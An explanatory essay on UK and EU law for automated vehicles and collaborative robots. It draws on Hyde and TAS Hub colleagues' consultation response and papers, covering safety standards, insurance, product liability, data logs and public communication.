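When Riley interviewed Hyde in February 2021, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland were consulting on how to regulate automated vehicles, with responses due by 18 March. Hyde was the corresponding author of a response from six members of the TAS Hub. The others were Sarvapali Ramchurn, Derek McAuley, Gary Burnett, Jiahong Chen (a research fellow at Horizon) and Didier Hawkey (who was writing a doctorate on product liability for autonomous vehicles). The response has 58 answers, of which 35 consist only of "Agreed", "Yes" or "No response". The other 23 contain the group's arguments, and the longest is about product liability.

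### How well should an automated vehicle drive?

According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, the Law Commissions proposed three possible standards. A vehicle might have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. Ramchurn and colleagues chose the human standard from *Nettleship v Weston*, a 1971 negligence case.

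In that case, a learner driver, Mrs Weston, failed to straighten out after a turn and hit a lamp post, breaking the kneecap of Mr Nettleship, the friend who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held that a learner must drive as well as a competent, experienced driver, even if she is not yet able to. It also halved Nettleship's damages because he had shared control of the car.

Ramchurn and colleagues argued that pedestrians and other road users should not have to expect one standard of safety from people and another from machines. This is a good reason to reject a lower standard for machines, since someone stepping onto a crossing has no time to work out whether a person or a machine is driving. It is a weaker reason to reject a higher standard, because a pedestrian loses little if the car is safer than she expects. Hyde had sounded less settled a month before the deadline, when he told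 Riley that whether to expect more of a vehicle than of a reasonably careful driver was "a really difficult question".

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows either answer. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. In June 2026 the Department proposed to set the standard at the level of those drivers, which is close to what Ramchurn and colleagues wanted, though there is no sign that they influenced it. The Department reasoned that careful drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It added that nobody had defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure.

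Some respondents to the Department's earlier call for evidence thought this too low for machines that never tire. The Department cites research that gives them some support. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. But one respondent feared that people would drive more aggressively around an over-cautious car.

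*Nettleship* also has a different purpose from the safety principles. Courts use it in negligence cases to judge one driver's conduct in a past accident, while the government must use the principles to decide in advance whether a vehicle will drive well enough on all its journeys.

Traffic law often relies on a driver's judgement, which Hyde thought would be hard to build into a machine. His examples, taken from the Law Commissions, were mounting the pavement to let an ambulance through and edging through a crowd when staying put would be more dangerous. Engineers would have to write rules for these cases, or find enough training data for the vehicle to learn to do these things only in those rare circumstances. The Highway Code makes this harder because it forbids driving on the pavement except in an emergency, but also tells drivers to avoid mounting the kerb when they make way for an emergency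 vehicle.

The Department for Transport's draft doesn't settle the ambulance case. Its principles include following the Highway Code and interacting safely with emergency services, but it doesn't say what vehicles should do if the two conflict. Riley suggested that a police officer who saw a human driver creep onto the pavement for an ambulance would probably take no action. The regulator of automated vehicles may be able to do the same, as the Department's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) promises a proportionate approach in which not every traffic infraction leads to an investigation.

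Ramchurn and colleagues also argued that a vehicle should give the person inside important information in several forms, including through touch, because almost a million people in the UK are severely or profoundly deaf. The 2024 Act similarly requires that anyone who could legally be in charge of a vehicle be able to perceive its request for a human to take over, so far as is reasonably practicable, and the rules must pay particular regard to disabled people.

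### Who pays after a crash?

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The insurer may also have to compensate the person in the driving seat, whom compulsory motor insurance normally doesn't cover. The scheme has not yet applied to a real crash, because it covers only vehicles the government has listed. As of June 2026 the government had listed none, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), writing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

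Ramchurn and colleagues saw a gap where an automated vehicle has no insurance. They wanted the Motor Insurers' Bureau schemes that compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, or equivalent schemes, to cover automated vehicles. The Department for Transport has since said it is working on this with the bureau.

Someone still has to establish whether the manufacturer was to blame if the insurer wants its money back, or if the car was only partly automated and the 2018 Act doesn't apply. Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway under its driver's supervision when it swerves into a motorcyclist. The driver may have nudged the wheel, the software may have misread a lane marking, or both may have happened. Ramchurn and colleagues thought that when a person and a complex system share the driving, it could be impossible in practice to prove a defect and its role in the crash, as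 the Consumer Protection Act 1987 requires. They also thought this uncertainty might put off insurers and buyers.

They also complained that the 1987 Act's definition of a defect was still unclear after three decades, although its drafters had expected judges to refine it. They wanted a review of the whole Act, since the problem extends well beyond vehicles.

Courts can reach a verdict even when a driver and an automated system share control. *Automated Vehicles* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes a Florida case over Tesla's Autopilot, a system that assists the driver. The jury awarded $329 million and assigned 33% of the liability to Tesla and a larger share to the driver. But an American jury's percentages are a poor guide to how a British judge would apply the 1987 Act.

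Records from the vehicle should make causation easier to prove. Draft UN guidelines would have the vehicle log when it starts and stops driving itself, and when a human brakes or steers in between. That would help the motorcyclist show who was in control, but it wouldn't settle whether misreading a worn lane marking counts as a defect.

The records also have to survive until the trial. The Law Commissions had suggested keeping them for about three years, the usual time limit for a personal injury claim. Ramchurn and colleagues objected that for a child the three years don't start until the eighteenth birthday. A girl hit by a car on her sixth birthday can sue until she is 21. The Law Commissions eventually recommended 39 months, which would let the company delete the data when she was nine. The government was still considering that recommendation in December 2025. Her parents could sue for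 her sooner, but if they didn't, she could lose the evidence. Storing records longer costs money and reduces privacy, so one compromise might be to do it only when a vehicle injures a child.

Ramchurn and colleagues wanted insurers to receive data only with the consent of the vehicle's users, because the owner is often one of several drivers and the data could reveal their routines. The government accepts that it may need to make companies share data with insurers, and industry expects guidance on consent if it does.

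Ramchurn and colleagues wanted investigators to examine near misses routinely, without waiting for someone to get hurt. The 2024 Act provides for independent inspectors who look for causes without assigning blame, as existing bodies do for air, rail and sea accidents. A separate regulator can investigate traffic infractions, such as running a red light, even if the vehicle hits nobody. Ramchurn and colleagues also suggested considering fines linked to a company's turnover, as in data protection law, where fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The Act allows fines, and the Department for Transport's call for evidence on the detailed rules, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, lists "monetary penalties" among its subjects.

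Most of this is unfinished. Lightwood (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final principles would come before it in 2027. The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

The Law Commission of England and Wales announced a review of product liability in 2025. The EU is further ahead, and its member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new directive that treats software as a product. The directive also lets a court presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Ramchurn and colleagues described much the same difficulty of proof, but the directive doesn't apply in Great Britain.

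### Do cobots need a law of their own?

Factories usually keep industrial robots in cages, but cobots are designed to work alongside people. In *Not the Law's First Rodeo*, Leesakul, Clos and Hyde (2024) considered whether the law is holding cobots back and concluded that existing law is adequate for the ones now in use. They draw on a 1996 article by the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued that a separate law of cyberspace would be like a "law of the horse", shallow and lacking the principles that unify the law. They argue that because the law adapted to the internet, it can probably adapt to cobots.

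Their best example is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It requires employers to keep their workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and puts a similar duty on those who design, make or supply equipment for use at work. That duty is broad enough to cover a robot's training data, though Parliament could hardly have had this in mind in 1974. Leesakul and colleagues say there could be a breach of the Act if a designer trains a robot only on data from white men who are six foot one, and it then moves dangerously around a shorter woman. The same goes for a robot that responds better to men's voices than to women's.

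Negligence is harder to apply, because several professionals may have worked on a robot that then makes its own decisions. Leesakul and colleagues reviewed proposals to treat robots like dangerous dogs, to make them legal persons, and to have manufacturers pay for accidents that were nobody's fault. They preferred compulsory insurance, with manufacturers, programmers and users sharing responsibility and data logs serving as evidence.

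They connect the logs with *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident. The connection is loose, because the rule is most useful when direct evidence is missing, and a log is direct evidence. But a log would help an injured worker more than the rule would, as long as the employer or manufacturer hands it over. Logs could also be used to monitor workers, so Leesakul and colleagues say employers will need to assess the risks to workers' privacy.

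The paper is wrong to say that product liability law applies only to domestic cobots, and the error matters to such a worker. The 1987 Act limits claims for damaged property to property for private use, but it covers personal injury from any defective product, including a factory robot.

The strongest evidence against their conclusion is in their own account of the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation. An annex recognises that people and machines may work together. But where dangerous contact remains possible, it requires guards or protective devices, and a protective device must stop people reaching the moving parts. A robot arm passing a worker a screwdriver is a moving part within reach. Leesakul and colleagues admit that the requirement could deter manufacturers from making such robots, yet judge the law adequate partly because current cobots can't truly collaborate. That reasoning is somewhat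 circular if cobots can't collaborate partly because the rules favour keeping them apart from people.

They may also read the regulation too strictly. It requires guards only "where risks persist", and one of the four protective measures in the international technical specification for cobots is to limit the robot's power and force, so an arm too slow and weak to hurt anyone might need no guard.

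Vecellio Segate and Daly (2023), in *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found important gaps in EU law, which they thought the Machinery Regulation had only partly filled, and called for a new EU regulation on health and safety. They even wanted robots to enforce safety rules on themselves and on their human colleagues, perhaps with the help of quantum computing. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Vecellio Segate and Daly are writing about cobots that learn and make decisions, and Leesakul and colleagues accept that fully collaborative robots may need new rules. Leesakul and colleagues' case is convincing for British workplace safety, but much less so for the EU's machinery rules.

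EU law has changed since they wrote the paper. They describe the AI Act as a proposal, but it entered into force in August 2024, a month before they presented the paper. They also discuss a planned AI liability directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025. The Machinery Regulation is due to apply from January 2027, and it is not yet clear how strictly authorities will interpret it.

### Explaining liability to the public

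Drivers will need to understand fairly intricate rules. While a vehicle drives itself, the "user-in-charge" in the driving seat is not responsible for how it drives, and may watch a built-in screen but not use a phone. If the vehicle signals for a human driver to take over, the user becomes responsible when the transition period ends, whether or not they have taken the wheel. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping allows at least ten seconds for this transition, but the 2024 Act does not specify a length. The user also remains liable for unpaid tolls.

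In 2021 Ramchurn and colleagues proposed that the company responsible for a vehicle should have a duty of transparency like the one in section 68 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires written consumer terms to be legible and in plain and intelligible language. They cited a 2019 article, *Assessing plain and intelligible language in the Consumer Rights Act*, in which Kathy Conklin, Hyde and Fabio Parente examined whether reading scores could help to judge if language is plain and intelligible. According to the University of Nottingham, the three found the legal test difficult to capture.

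A reading score estimates how hard a text is from features that a computer can count. A common one, the Flesch reading ease score, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

and a higher score means an easier text. "You must take over when the alarm sounds" has eight words and ten syllables and scores about 93. "The occupant shall assume control upon expiry of the transition period" has 11 words and 22 syllables and scores about 26. The score picks out the legalistic sentence, but the easy one still leaves out how long the driver has and who pays if they are late. A regulator could use a low score as a warning, but a high one wouldn't prove that drivers understood their position.

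Four years later Hyde returned to the subject in *Steering through uncertainty* (2025), written by Akarsu and Shukla with Peter Winter, Daria Onitiu, Mohammad Naiseh, Elena Nichele, Justyna Lisinska and Hyde. They reviewed 90 academic articles from 2015 to 2024 on how people learn who is responsible when an automated vehicle causes harm. They found that this communication is often reactive, inconsistent and poorly matched to what the public understands. They blame ambiguous terms and the lack of standard procedures, and want companies and policymakers to develop ways of explaining liability that work even while the law is uncertain. The review is good evidence of what researchers have found, but weaker evidence of what car dealers and insurers tell their customers now.

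Naiseh, a computer scientist at Bournemouth University, described a related TAS Hub project to Riley in *Trusting Autonomous Transport (Projects Episode)*. He said that people assign more liability to an automated vehicle than to a human driver in a similar accident. He also pointed out that a cyberattack might cause a crash that is neither the manufacturer's fault nor the driver's. Ramchurn and colleagues had similarly doubted in 2021 whether it would be fair to hold a remote operator liable after an attack blocked the connection to the vehicle.

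The government has proposed to stop companies from using some ambiguous terms, such as "driverless" and "self-driving", to promote vehicles that it hasn't authorised, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. Its own term "careful and competent" may also need clarifying, because members of the public often found it somewhat ambiguous in workshops for the Department for Transport.

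### Robots in museums and on cleaning teams

Hyde has also joined larger teams that study what staff think of robots. In 2023 he and nine co-authors published a paper on a robot that disinfects public spaces with ultraviolet light. The paper dealt partly with whether professional cleaners would trust such a robot as a teammate, and its title includes the quotation "They're not going to do all the tasks we do".

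In April 2025 Cameron, Hyde and nine co-authors presented a study of telepresence robots in museums at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, in Yokohama. A telepresence robot carries a camera and a screen, and someone elsewhere steers it and talks through it. A person who can't travel could use one to tour a gallery. The study reports museum professionals' views on whether such robots are acceptable and whether museums would adopt them.

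Liability is easier to decide for these robots than for cobots. A person is usually controlling the robot, so if it knocks over a vase, a court can judge whether that person took enough care. A dropped connection or a fault in the robot's own navigation would still raise the problem of shared control.
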